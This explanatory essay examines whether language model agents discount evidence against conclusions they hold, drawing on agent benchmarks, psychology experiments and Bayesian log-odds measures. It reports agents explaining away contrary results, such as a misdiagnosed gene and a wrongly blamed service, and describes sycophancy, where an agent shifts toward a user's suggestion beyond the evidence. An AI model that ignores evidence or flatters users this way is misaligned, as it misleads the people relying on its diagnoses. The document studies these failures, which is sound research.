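# Do Language Model Agents Discard Evidence Against Their Conclusions?

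## What would count as protecting a conclusion from evidence?

A language model agent is a program that uses a text-generating AI model to carry out a task over many steps. It searches, runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Along the way it may settle on an answer, a guess about what has gone wrong, or a plan. Researchers have begun to ask whether agents then give too little weight to later evidence against those conclusions. Psychologists have asked much the same about people for decades. One form of the problem in people is motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) uses the psychologist Ziva Kunda's definition, which is roughly that people tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach.

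Diagnosing software failures provides an example. Large online services consist of many small programs that call one another, so a failure in one causes problems in others. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had agents look for the source of such failures, a task called root cause analysis (RCA). In one case, the fault was a delay in the authentication service of Train Ticket, a test application with 64 services. One of the agent's tools ranked that service first among the suspects, while another ranked a memory reading from the payment service first. The agent looked for processor or memory problems in the authentication service and found none. It then dismissed the service's slowness as a symptom of a fault elsewhere and blamed the payment service.

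The agent protected a conclusion if it had already settled on the payment service when it explained the delay away, because the delay was then evidence against a conclusion it held. If it was still comparing two suspects, it compared them badly but had no conclusion to protect yet. The final answer is the same in both cases, which is most of what makes the subject difficult.

### The parts of an agent

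A language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To answer, it can use its parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and its context window, which is the text it can read as it produces its next output. The window is large but finite, and Luo and colleagues point out that the measurements from a big system can easily overflow it, so somebody has to decide what the agent sees.

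Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text is some, but not very strong, evidence of how the model reached its answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who compares the reader of such text to a fitness trainer on the phone who hears sounds of effort but cannot tell whether anyone has done the crunches.

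Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search or a database query, receives the result as new text, and reasons again with that text in view. The scaffold is the software around the model that formats the prompts, routes the tool calls and keeps the history. Some agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the scaffold saves outside the context window and puts back later, perhaps in another session. An agent can therefore carry a conclusion forward as a sentence in the history or in a saved note, which the model reads again.

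### Where evidence gets lost

Contrary evidence is evidence that should lower confidence in the conclusion. An agent may never look for such evidence. It may also find the evidence but not read it, read it but give it too little weight, or accept it but carry on as before.

Some agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of fault diagnosis in cloud systems, settled on a plausible hypothesis after inspecting one abnormal service and stopped before checking any competing explanation. Tools can make this worse by collecting only supporting evidence. One tool in the study by Luo and colleagues gathers observations that support whatever candidate the agent names. When the candidate was wrong, the agent kept it in 83% of calls. This is hard to attribute entirely to how the agent weighed evidence, since the tool had collected only one side.

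An agent can find a document without reading it, because a search tool usually returns a list of short snippets and the agent decides which documents to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, record finding and reading separately, using small invented document collections in which they know what every document supports. They gave agents a wrong hypothesis and compared the results with runs that started without one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which any contrary document turned up fell by 55.5 percentage points. For GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, that share did not fall, but accuracy still dropped by 21.2 points. The two models failed at different steps, which a score on final answers would not have shown. Xiao and Yu count a document as read only if the agent opens it in full, but their nine-word snippets often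 include the main point, so an agent may have seen evidence that they count as unread.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of an agent protecting a conclusion from evidence it had plainly seen. The agent had to run experiments to diagnose one hidden fault in a simulated organism with 20 genes. In one session it suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three different directions. Each time, the result fit the true fault and conflicted with a fault in G008. The agent ran experiments for another 14 steps and then diagnosed G008.

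Accepting evidence and then ignoring it is harder to catch, because the researcher needs a record that the agent accepted the evidence. For example, an agent might write that the authentication service is causing the trouble, then restart the payment service because that was the next item in its plan. Two entries in Riddell and colleagues' catalogue of 16 reasoning failures are close to this. "Failure to update belief" covers an agent that does not retract a claim after later results contradict it, and "internal contradiction" covers statements that cannot both be true. An annotator can mark either one from the transcript. An agent's actions are a poor substitute for a record of what it accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 of Gogleva and colleagues' medium-difficulty organisms to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. It could restore an organism without the right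 diagnosis because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another.

### How far confidence should fall

To say that an agent gave evidence too little weight, one has to know how much weight it deserved. The usual standard is Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{P(e)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is a piece of evidence. *P(h)* is the confidence in the hypothesis before the evidence arrives (the prior), and *P(h | e)* is the confidence afterwards. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) defend the rule by arguing that other ways of updating need more evidence, on average, to be as accurate.

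With two rival hypotheses, the arithmetic is easier in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For example, an agent might be 0.90 confident that the payment service is at fault and give the remaining 0.10 to authentication. It then finds a log entry of a kind that appears in 60% of authentication faults and 20% of payment faults. The entry is three times as likely if authentication is at fault, so the odds on payment fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the agent's confidence should fall to 0.75.

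The agent should therefore still blame payment, and an unchanged answer alone does not show that it made a mistake. It would be wrong, however, to keep its confidence at 0.90, as if the log entry did not exist. A second, independent entry of the same strength should lower its confidence to 0.50, and a third to 0.25, by which time the answer ought to have changed. An agent that discards each entry as it arrives will keep blaming payment.

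Discounting means giving contrary evidence less weight than it deserves and less than equally strong supporting evidence gets. Suppose an agent puts the probability of a payment fault at 0.90. An entry three times likelier under that fault should raise the probability to about 0.96. If the agent updates on that entry but not on an equally strong contrary one, it is discounting. If it barely updates on either, it has a different problem, which psychologists call conservatism. In experiments in the 1960s, people saw coloured chips from one of two bags and judged which bag the chips had come from, with no obvious reason to prefer either. Hahn and Harris recount that people shifted in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule required, and that researchers never fully explained why.

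The ratio also depends on how the evidence was produced. *Diviner* (2026), which deals with failures in large computing infrastructure, gives the example of a log search that returns nothing. The empty result can count against a hypothesis only if the search ran properly with the right target, time range and permissions. A timeout establishes nothing. If a timeout is equally likely whichever service is at fault, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent's confidence should not change, and an agent that ignores the timeout is not discounting evidence.

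Researchers who build the environment themselves can calculate the likelihood ratios and compare the agent with an ideal observer that updates by Bayes' rule. In a real outage, nobody knows these ratios, so how much the evidence should have changed the agent's confidence is a matter of judgement.

### Explanations that look alike

Science News describes a study in which agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 laboratory reasoning tasks. The figure doesn't show why they ignored it. If the agent in the payment example stays at 0.90, there are at least five possible reasons, and more than one may apply.

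It may have a motive: some goal that the payment diagnosis serves, such as closing the incident quickly.

An agent may be biased without a motive. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour the current hypothesis, does not require anyone to want the hypothesis to be true, and Hahn and Harris note that the experiment that made the term famous did not examine motivation. The order of search results can also sway agents that have no earlier conclusion to defend. When Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on a page of search results so that the misleading one came first, nine of ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points.

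An agent may also ignore evidence through inattention or lack of ability. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. In 97.54% of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the solution, but it used the command in only 0.53%. Some of that may be reluctance to use what looks like a cheat. On a different benchmark, though, the share of discovered solutions that the model used rose from about 18% to 46% when it reasoned at greater length, which suggests inattention more than reluctance.

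Lack of ability may also explain the G008 case. Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models full experimental logs from earlier sessions. When the log came with two candidate causes and the result expected from each, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, it fell to between 51% and 74%. A model that has to do this may keep G008 because it didn't recognize that the results counted against G008.

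Another possibility is that the user suggested the payment service and the agent is deferring to them. This is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want, beyond what the evidence warrants. A sycophantic agent might readily drop the same hypothesis if it had come from anywhere else.

Finally, the agent may be right to hold firm. If it had good grounds for a confidence of 0.99, the same log entry should lower that only to 0.97, which looks stubborn to an observer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers reversed the evidence in biological data. On tasks about genes, agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs. When meaningless labels replaced the gene names, they followed it in 93%. So the agents could read the data, but what they already knew about the genes had overridden it. A scientist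 who knows a well-studied gene should also hesitate before believing one file that contradicts the literature, but an agent whose job is to report what the file shows should still report it.

Psychologists have long had a similar difficulty telling whether people resist evidence because of what they want to be true or because of what they already believe. The two often coincide, so they predict the same resistance to the same evidence, which Hutmacher and colleagues call an observational equivalence problem. Models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can restart the same model from the same point with a single thing changed, as Gogleva and colleagues did when they supplied the predictions and then withheld them.

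### "Held" and "motive" without feelings

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define bias in a language model as a systematic, reproducible departure from a computable correct answer. They ask the model each question twice, with and without the feature that might cause the bias, and measure the bias as the difference between the two responses. "Held" and "motive" can be defined just as plainly, without taking a view on whether models feel anything.

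A held conclusion is an answer, hypothesis or plan that the model has stated, been given or stored before the new evidence arrives. Anyone with the transcript can check for one. Its origin may matter, which is why Xiao and Yu test both a wrong hypothesis from the user and a hypothesis that the agent generated itself. This definition is broad enough to include a guess that the model mentions once and never uses again, as well as one that steers everything it does afterwards, so it helps to also check whether the conclusion affects later searches, reported confidence and actions.

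Motive is harder to establish. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what models report about their own motivation, which of two tasks they choose, how much effort they make, and how well they perform. One of its questions is whether the reports are related to the behaviour, so a model's statement that it does or does not want a conclusion is weak evidence of its motive.

A cleaner test changes only the goal. Two copies of the model read the same log, but under one copy's instructions, blaming the payment service finishes the job, and under the other's, blaming authentication does. If each copy leans toward the culprit that suits its goal, the goal has affected how it judged the evidence, which is all "motive" needs to mean. Without a test like this, the word explains very little. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns that explaining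 beliefs by motives is circular without a concrete mechanism, such as a one-sided search or a habit of crediting only convenient evidence. Otherwise, the belief's usefulness is the only evidence that a motive produced it.

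## How do psychologists test whether people resist unwelcome evidence?

Psychologists usually give the same evidence to groups of people who differ in one respect, such as what they believed beforehand or what they have just done, and compare how the groups respond. The comparison is valid only if the groups don't differ in any other way. In one famous design they did, and it took more than fifty years for anyone to work out how this affected the results.

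### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists can know exactly how much weight a piece of evidence deserves by making it worthless. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 high school students in one experiment and 144 undergraduates in another tried an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, regardless of how they had done. In a debriefing, the experimenters then explained that they had assigned the results at random beforehand.

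After that, the feedback was no evidence of anyone's ability. Participants had received their feedback at random, so the two groups should have rated themselves about equally. But the impressions the feedback had created largely remained, and the groups still rated themselves differently. This is belief perseverance, which means keeping a belief after losing the evidence that produced it.

People can apparently keep a discredited belief even when they have no wish to believe it. In the second experiment, other students watched the whole session, including the debriefing, and also kept their mistaken impressions of the participant, even though the feedback wasn't about their own abilities. Ross and colleagues suspected that people explain the feedback to themselves and still believe the explanation after learning that the feedback was false. For example, a student who hears that she is good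 at judging the notes may remember that her friends confide in her, and the debriefing doesn't change that memory. A longer debriefing, which also described how such impressions persist, generally corrected participants' impressions of themselves.

### Judging mixed evidence

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper selected 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated the anti-deterrence study as 1.8 points better. The researchers had swapped the two studies' methods for some students, so a real difference in quality cannot explain these ratings.

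Students who supported the death penalty also reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Reading the same mixed evidence had apparently moved the two groups' views further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarization.

The biased ratings have replicated much better than the polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues, and polarization when people reported their own change on capital punishment. But people may misjudge how much their views have changed, and replications that compared each person's stated view before and after the evidence did not find the groups moving apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from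 cases in which someone with no real opinion settles on a moderate one.

A more basic problem is that all 48 students read both studies, so there was no comparison group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) adapted the original materials and randomly assigned each online participant two reports, each of which could be for deterrence, against it or inconclusive. Participants who received one report on each side rated them much as the Stanford students had. Yet both supporters and opponents of the death penalty believed in deterrence more after two favourable reports than after two unfavourable ones, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their attitudes to the penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

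People can call a report weak and still move toward its conclusion, so their rating of the evidence is a poor measure of how much weight they gave it. The same is true of a model's criticism of a document.

In their results, each contrary report lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each favourable report raised it by only 0.12. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that supporters gave contrary reports more weight. Someone near the top of a scale has little room to move up. A confident reasoner who follows Bayes' rule also lowers a belief more than they raise it on equally strong evidence, as in the payment-service example.

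A more dramatic claim is that contrary evidence backfires, strengthening the belief it contradicts. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported this for corrections to mock news articles, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. According to Guess and Coppock, Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of that experiment on different issues and found backfire in one. In Guess and Coppock's own three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. These are average effects, so a few people could still have moved away from the evidence. People could also have discounted the evidence by moving toward it, but not far enough.

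Polarization would not prove that anyone had reasoned badly, either. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else matters, their beliefs must move in the same direction under Bayes' rule. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that their beliefs can move apart if they also disagree about something that affects what the evidence means.

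Two people can read the same report, both follow Bayes' rule exactly, and end up further apart because they trust its source differently. Suppose Anna is 60% confident that a drug works and Ben is 40% confident. They read a report that it works. Both think that an honest source reports the truth 90% of the time, and that a dishonest one reports the opposite of the truth 90% of the time. Anna is 90% sure that this source is honest, and Ben is 90% sure that it is dishonest. For Anna, the probability of such a report is 0.82 if the drug works and 0.18 if it does not, so her confidence rises to about 87%. For Ben the two probabilities are swapped, so his confidence falls to about 13%. If either is unreasonable about the source, the fault lies in what they believed before reading the report.

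### Choosing what evidence to look for

In these experiments the researchers decided what people read, whereas Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, published in 1960, lets people gather evidence for themselves. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each set fit. They were to announce the rule once they were confident of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but only six students got it right without first announcing a wrong one. A typical student guessed that the numbers go up by two, tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time and grew more confident.

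Many people took this as proof that we look for confirmation and avoid refutation. Klayman and Ha disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They pointed out that the students were using a positive test strategy, which means checking cases that should get a "yes" if the hypothesis is right. A "no" would still refute the hypothesis, but the students could never get one this way, because every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order.

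Outside Wason's puzzle, positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose 10 of 100 servers are going to crash, and an engineer has a rule that also picks out 10 servers, six of them correctly. She has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a mistake if she checks a server the rule picks out, but only a 4 in 90 chance if she checks one of the others. The number of positive tests someone runs therefore doesn't measure bias on its own. The same caution applies to language models, which researchers have since tested on Wason's puzzle.

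Selective exposure experiments test whether people avoid unwelcome evidence when they can choose what to read. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose from a list of articles whose titles reveal which side they take. The researcher compares how often participants pick articles that agree with them and articles that don't. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart et al., 2009) pooled these experiments and found a moderate preference, of 0.36 standard deviations, for information that agreed with participants' views or decisions. The preference reversed when the opposing information would help people with a goal they were pursuing.

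This is decent evidence that people choose what to read one-sidedly, but it doesn't show why. Someone who believes a claim will reasonably expect articles that deny it to be less accurate, and may skip them to save time. A fair test needs articles that the reader expects to be equally reliable, which is hard to arrange when they disagree about the facts.

### Standing by one's own words and choices

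Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people relieve it by changing their attitudes. If he was right, just saying or choosing something could make a person defend it.

Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe the best-known test, which Festinger and Carlsmith published in 1959. Students did a deliberately boring task, turning pegs on a board. The experimenters then hired them to tell the next student that it had been interesting. Students who received $1 for the lie generally came to believe it, while students who received $20 did not. The usual explanation is that $20 is reason enough to lie, whereas someone who lied for $1 lacks that excuse and can ease the conflict by deciding that the task was not so dull. Psychologists call this design induced compliance.

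Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of pay. They asked students to write an essay in favour of a policy the students disliked, and reminded some that they could refuse but just told others to begin. According to the theory, only students who feel free to refuse should need to change their attitude. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies.

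Having a choice made no difference to students' attitudes. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, students who were free to refuse averaged 2.60 afterwards, and students who were simply told to write averaged 2.66. The first group did feel freer, rating their freedom to decline at 6.50, compared with 4.44 in the second. The group that wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so writing in favour of the policy shifted attitudes a little, whether or not students had a choice.

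That small shift may not come from dissonance. People who spend five minutes listing reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing, and Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out. Students who wrote the unwelcome essay did report more discomfort than the neutral group, as the theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy, contrary to the theory. The same doubt applies to versions of the task run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, since a model can reread its own arguments when it gives its opinion.

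Critics of the replication objected that even the students who received a plain instruction felt moderately free, which could have weakened the comparison. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher perceived freedom in that condition and still claimed support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition. The study that the replication followed had 10 per condition and reported an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. The theory may still be correct in some form, but its most popular experiment is not strong evidence for it.

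The free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, tests whether choosing something makes a person like it more. Participants rate or rank a set of household objects, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The spread is the amount that the chosen object rose plus the amount that the rejected object fell. The spread was positive in study after study, and psychologists concluded that people had persuaded themselves that they had chosen well.

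Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the spread can be positive even if nobody's attitude changes. This can happen because ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives the researcher more information about what the person already preferred.

Suppose 100 people each give both a toaster and a hairdryer 6 out of 10. In truth, half of them like the toaster at 7 and the hairdryer at 5, while the other half like them the other way round. None of them ever changes their mind. When they choose, 75 take the object they truly prefer and 25 take the other on a whim. They then rate both objects again, with errors that cancel out on average. Among the 75, the chosen object rises from 6 to 7 and the rejected one falls from 6 to 5, for a spread of 2. Among the 25, the spread is −2. The average is

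$$\frac{75 \times 2 + 25 \times (-2)}{100} = 1$$

The experiment measures a spread of one point even though nobody's preferences have changed, because the choices reveal which way the first ratings were wrong.

Brehm compared people who chose between objects with a control group who rated them twice but never chose, which did not solve the problem. To calculate spread the same way for both groups, he excluded anyone who chose the object they had first rated lower, about a quarter of participants in such studies. These people were the most likely to reverse their ratings the second time. The control group still included people like them, so its spread was smaller for reasons unrelated to choosing.

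Zero is not a safe standard of comparison either. Selinger and Tapp simulated a person who ranks 12 objects with some random error and whose preferences never change. The expected spread was about +0.70 positions when the person chose between the objects ranked sixth and seventh. It was −1.03 when the choice was between the first and last objects, because objects at the two ends can only move inward.

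Chen and Risen addressed this by having a second group rank the items twice before choosing. In the toaster example, this group would also show a spread of 1, which its choices could not have caused because they came after both rankings. Only the extra spread in the group that chose between the two rankings can be an effect of choosing. Selinger and Tapp note that the extra spread in Chen and Risen's own experiment was slight and gave only weak support to the theory.

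Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The toaster example still stands, since it needs only one set of numbers that works. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot and colleagues removed the flaw by having people choose blindly between holiday destinations, so that their preferences could not guide the choice. The participants' ratings still changed afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), pooled studies that avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

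The effect is probably real, but its cause is less certain, and two possible explanations don't require any discomfort. Selinger and Tapp point out that choosing may make people think harder about two objects, which makes their later rankings more precise. People may also remember what they chose and want to give a matching answer.

### Isolating a motive

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) offers an explanation of how wanting a conclusion could affect what people believe. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to be right, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In her account, a directional goal affects which memories people search and which rules of inference they apply. But they still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and if they can't, they give up the answer they wanted.

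*Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992) tested whether people demand more evidence before accepting bad news. The researchers told students that a paper strip would test their saliva for an enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. They told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had a deficiency linked to later illness. Students who got the bad result took longer to accept it and were more likely to retest themselves.

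The students all saw the same evidence and only its meaning for them differed, which makes this experiment a much better test than comparing people who already disagree. But it changed both how welcome the news was and how expected it was. A student who feels healthy has good reason to be surprised by a bad result, and it is sensible to double-check surprising results.

A formula in Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, shows why the two are hard to separate. It describes someone whose new belief falls between the old one and the one that Bayes' rule requires:

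$$\text{new belief} = \chi \times \text{old belief} + (1-\chi) \times \text{Bayesian belief}$$

If someone starts at 0.90 and should fall to 0.75, a χ of 0.5 means they stop halfway, at 0.825. They may have a fixed habit of updating halfway, which is conservatism, or they may be trading accuracy for the comfort of staying near their old belief, which is motivated updating. A researcher who sees only the 0.825 cannot tell which explanation is right.

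Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) gets around this by making the evidence uninformative. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers on politically charged subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. Each person gave their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying the answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and they had to judge which.

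Suppose someone's median is 40 and the message says that the answer is greater than 40. The truthful source sends this message if the answer is above 40, which the person considers 50% likely. The lying source sends it if the answer is below 40, which they also consider 50% likely. If *x* is the true answer and *m* is the median, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{“greater”} \mid \text{truthful})}{P(\text{“greater”} \mid \text{lying})} = \frac{P(x > m)}{P(x < m)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1$$

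The message should therefore not change the person's trust in the source. This holds however strong or strange their earlier beliefs are, because the median already reflects those beliefs. But people trusted the source more when its message suited their political party. Neither conservatism in updating nor a strong prior can produce that difference, so a motive is the natural explanation.

The design relies on people giving their real median. If someone says 40 but thinks the true number is probably higher, they have a legitimate reason to trust a source that says "greater". This is a practical difficulty when testing a model, because its answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next.

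### Adapting the designs to models

Researchers can run any of these procedures on a language model with a few prompts, but they can draw the same inference as psychologists only if they also keep the comparison that supports it.

| Design | What it controls for | What a version for models would have to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| False feedback, then debriefing | Real differences in ability, because chance decides the feedback | Random false results, and a clear retraction that the model has demonstrably read |
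| Mixed studies | Quality of the methods, by swapping them between findings | The same swap, groups that see only one side, and a measure of belief separate from ratings of the evidence |
| 2-4-6 task | Unequal access to evidence, because everyone can run any test and gets a truthful answer | A known rule, and some cases where positive tests can refute the first guess |
| Selective exposure | Availability of evidence, because both sides are on offer | Sources that the model expects to be equally reliable, with their position visible before it opens them |
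| Induced compliance | The act of arguing, when only pay or freedom to refuse differs | The same essay in the context window in every condition |
| Free choice | Earlier preferences, but only if the choice is blind or a second group chooses last | A random or blind choice, and repeated ratings to measure how much answers vary by chance |
| Saliva test | The evidence itself, because every strip looks the same | Identical tool results with opposite consequences for the goal, and equal expectations of each outcome |
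| Truthful or lying source | Earlier beliefs, because the message is about the person's own median | A median that holds up over repeated runs, and messages that favour the goal in only some of the cases |

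## How is the weight given to evidence measured?

In the payment-service example, the same log entry should lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75 but a confidence of 0.99 only to 0.97, so the change in probability is a poor measure of how much weight an agent gave the evidence. Researchers therefore convert probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which the same evidence should always shift by the same amount.

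### A coefficient for each kind of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

$$\ln\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} + \ln\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)}$$

Here *¬h* is the rival hypothesis, and the last term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9:1, or log-odds of 2.20. The log entry is three times as likely if authentication is at fault, so it subtracts ln 3, or 1.10, which leaves log-odds of 1.10 and a probability of 0.75. If the starting confidence were 0.99, the entry would still subtract 1.10 from the log-odds. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to test a model that judges which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Each chip should add or subtract a fixed amount, whatever the model's previous confidence.

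To find out how an agent really weighs evidence, a researcher can record its confidence before and after many pieces of evidence with known likelihood ratios, and then fit a regression:

$$L_{\text{after}} = \alpha + \beta_0 L_{\text{before}} + \beta_{+} S + \beta_{-} C + \varepsilon$$

*L* is the agent's log-odds for the conclusion it holds. If a piece of evidence supports that conclusion, *S* is its log likelihood ratio and *C* is zero. If the evidence is contrary, *C* is its log likelihood ratio, which is negative, and *S* is zero. For an ideal observer, *α* is zero and all three coefficients are 1.

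The economist David Grether proposed a simpler version in 1980, with one coefficient for the prior and one for all evidence. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes how to estimate it. In an experiment on people, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found average coefficients of 0.681 for the prior and 2.196 for the evidence. The participants overreacted to new information, unlike those in the 1960s experiments with coloured chips. Neither result shows whether people gave less weight to evidence on one side, because a single coefficient covers all the evidence.

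An agent is conservative if *β₊* and *β₋* are both 0.5. An agent is discounting if *β₋* is below both 1 and *β₊*. The table shows three agents with a prior coefficient of 1 that start at 0.90 and read log entries with a likelihood ratio of 3 in either direction.

| Agent | *β₊* | *β₋* | After one supporting entry | After one contrary entry | After three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
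| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Discounting | 1 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

After one contrary entry, the conservative and discounting agents are 84% and 87% confident, a small difference given how much a model's answers vary. They are therefore hard to tell apart in an experiment that presents only contrary evidence. They differ much more when the evidence is balanced. Three entries on each side should cancel out, but the discounting agent goes from 90% to 99% confident.

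Equal movements in probability can also hide discounting. If an agent at 0.90 rises by 6.4 points on a supporting entry and falls by 6.4 points on a contrary one, it has given the contrary entry only about half the weight it deserved, measured in log-odds.

The prior's coefficient can also make an agent appear to discount contrary evidence. Suppose an agent weighs both kinds of evidence correctly but has a *β₀* of 1.2, so that it becomes surer of its conclusion every time it reconsiders. If its log-odds start at 2.20, a supporting entry raises them by 1.54 and a contrary one lowers them by only 0.66. A researcher who looked only at these changes would conclude that the agent was ignoring contrary evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), which fits a similar regression to people, warns against interpreting the extra coefficients for confirming evidence without also considering the prior's coefficient.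 Irrelevant text is a useful check because it should change nothing, but it would raise this agent's probability from 0.90 to 0.93.

### Models both underreact and overreact

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared observed changes in log-odds with those expected under Bayes' rule, for models from five families. For example, they measured how the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's probability of naming Jane Austen as a favourite author relative to William Shakespeare. Every model's log-odds changed less than Bayes' rule required. The slopes of observed against expected change that they list for small and large models in each family range from 0.30 to 0.48.

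The expected change was calculated from the model's own probabilities for the evidence, so the slope measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. A model with consistent probabilities could still be wrong about novelists. The slope also varied with how improbable the evidence text was, which suggests that the underreaction is partly due to the choice of sentences. The models had up to about 14 billion parameters and had not received the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

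Newer models overreacted to evidence in a more realistic task. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues built 96,000 test cases from published biology data. In each, the model judges a hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in one line of cancer cells, and sees up to 16 related results one at a time. Igoe and colleagues then checked how much more often hypotheses turned out to be true after large updates than after small ones.

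Their slope predicts outcomes from updates, rather than the reverse, so a value below 1 means the updates were too large. It was below 1 for every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest was 0.13, for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Random variation in stated probabilities may account for some of that, since it also makes updates look too large. On average, though, every model updated in the right direction after both supporting and refuting results.

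Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, compared how a model changes its risk estimate when a patient worsens and when a patient improves. Using 4,545 real transitions in intensive-care patients, they held the model's previous estimate fixed and edited the breathing measurements to show matched worsening or improvement. Strong worsening raised the estimated risk of needing a ventilator by 45 percentage points, and strong improvement lowered it by 26.

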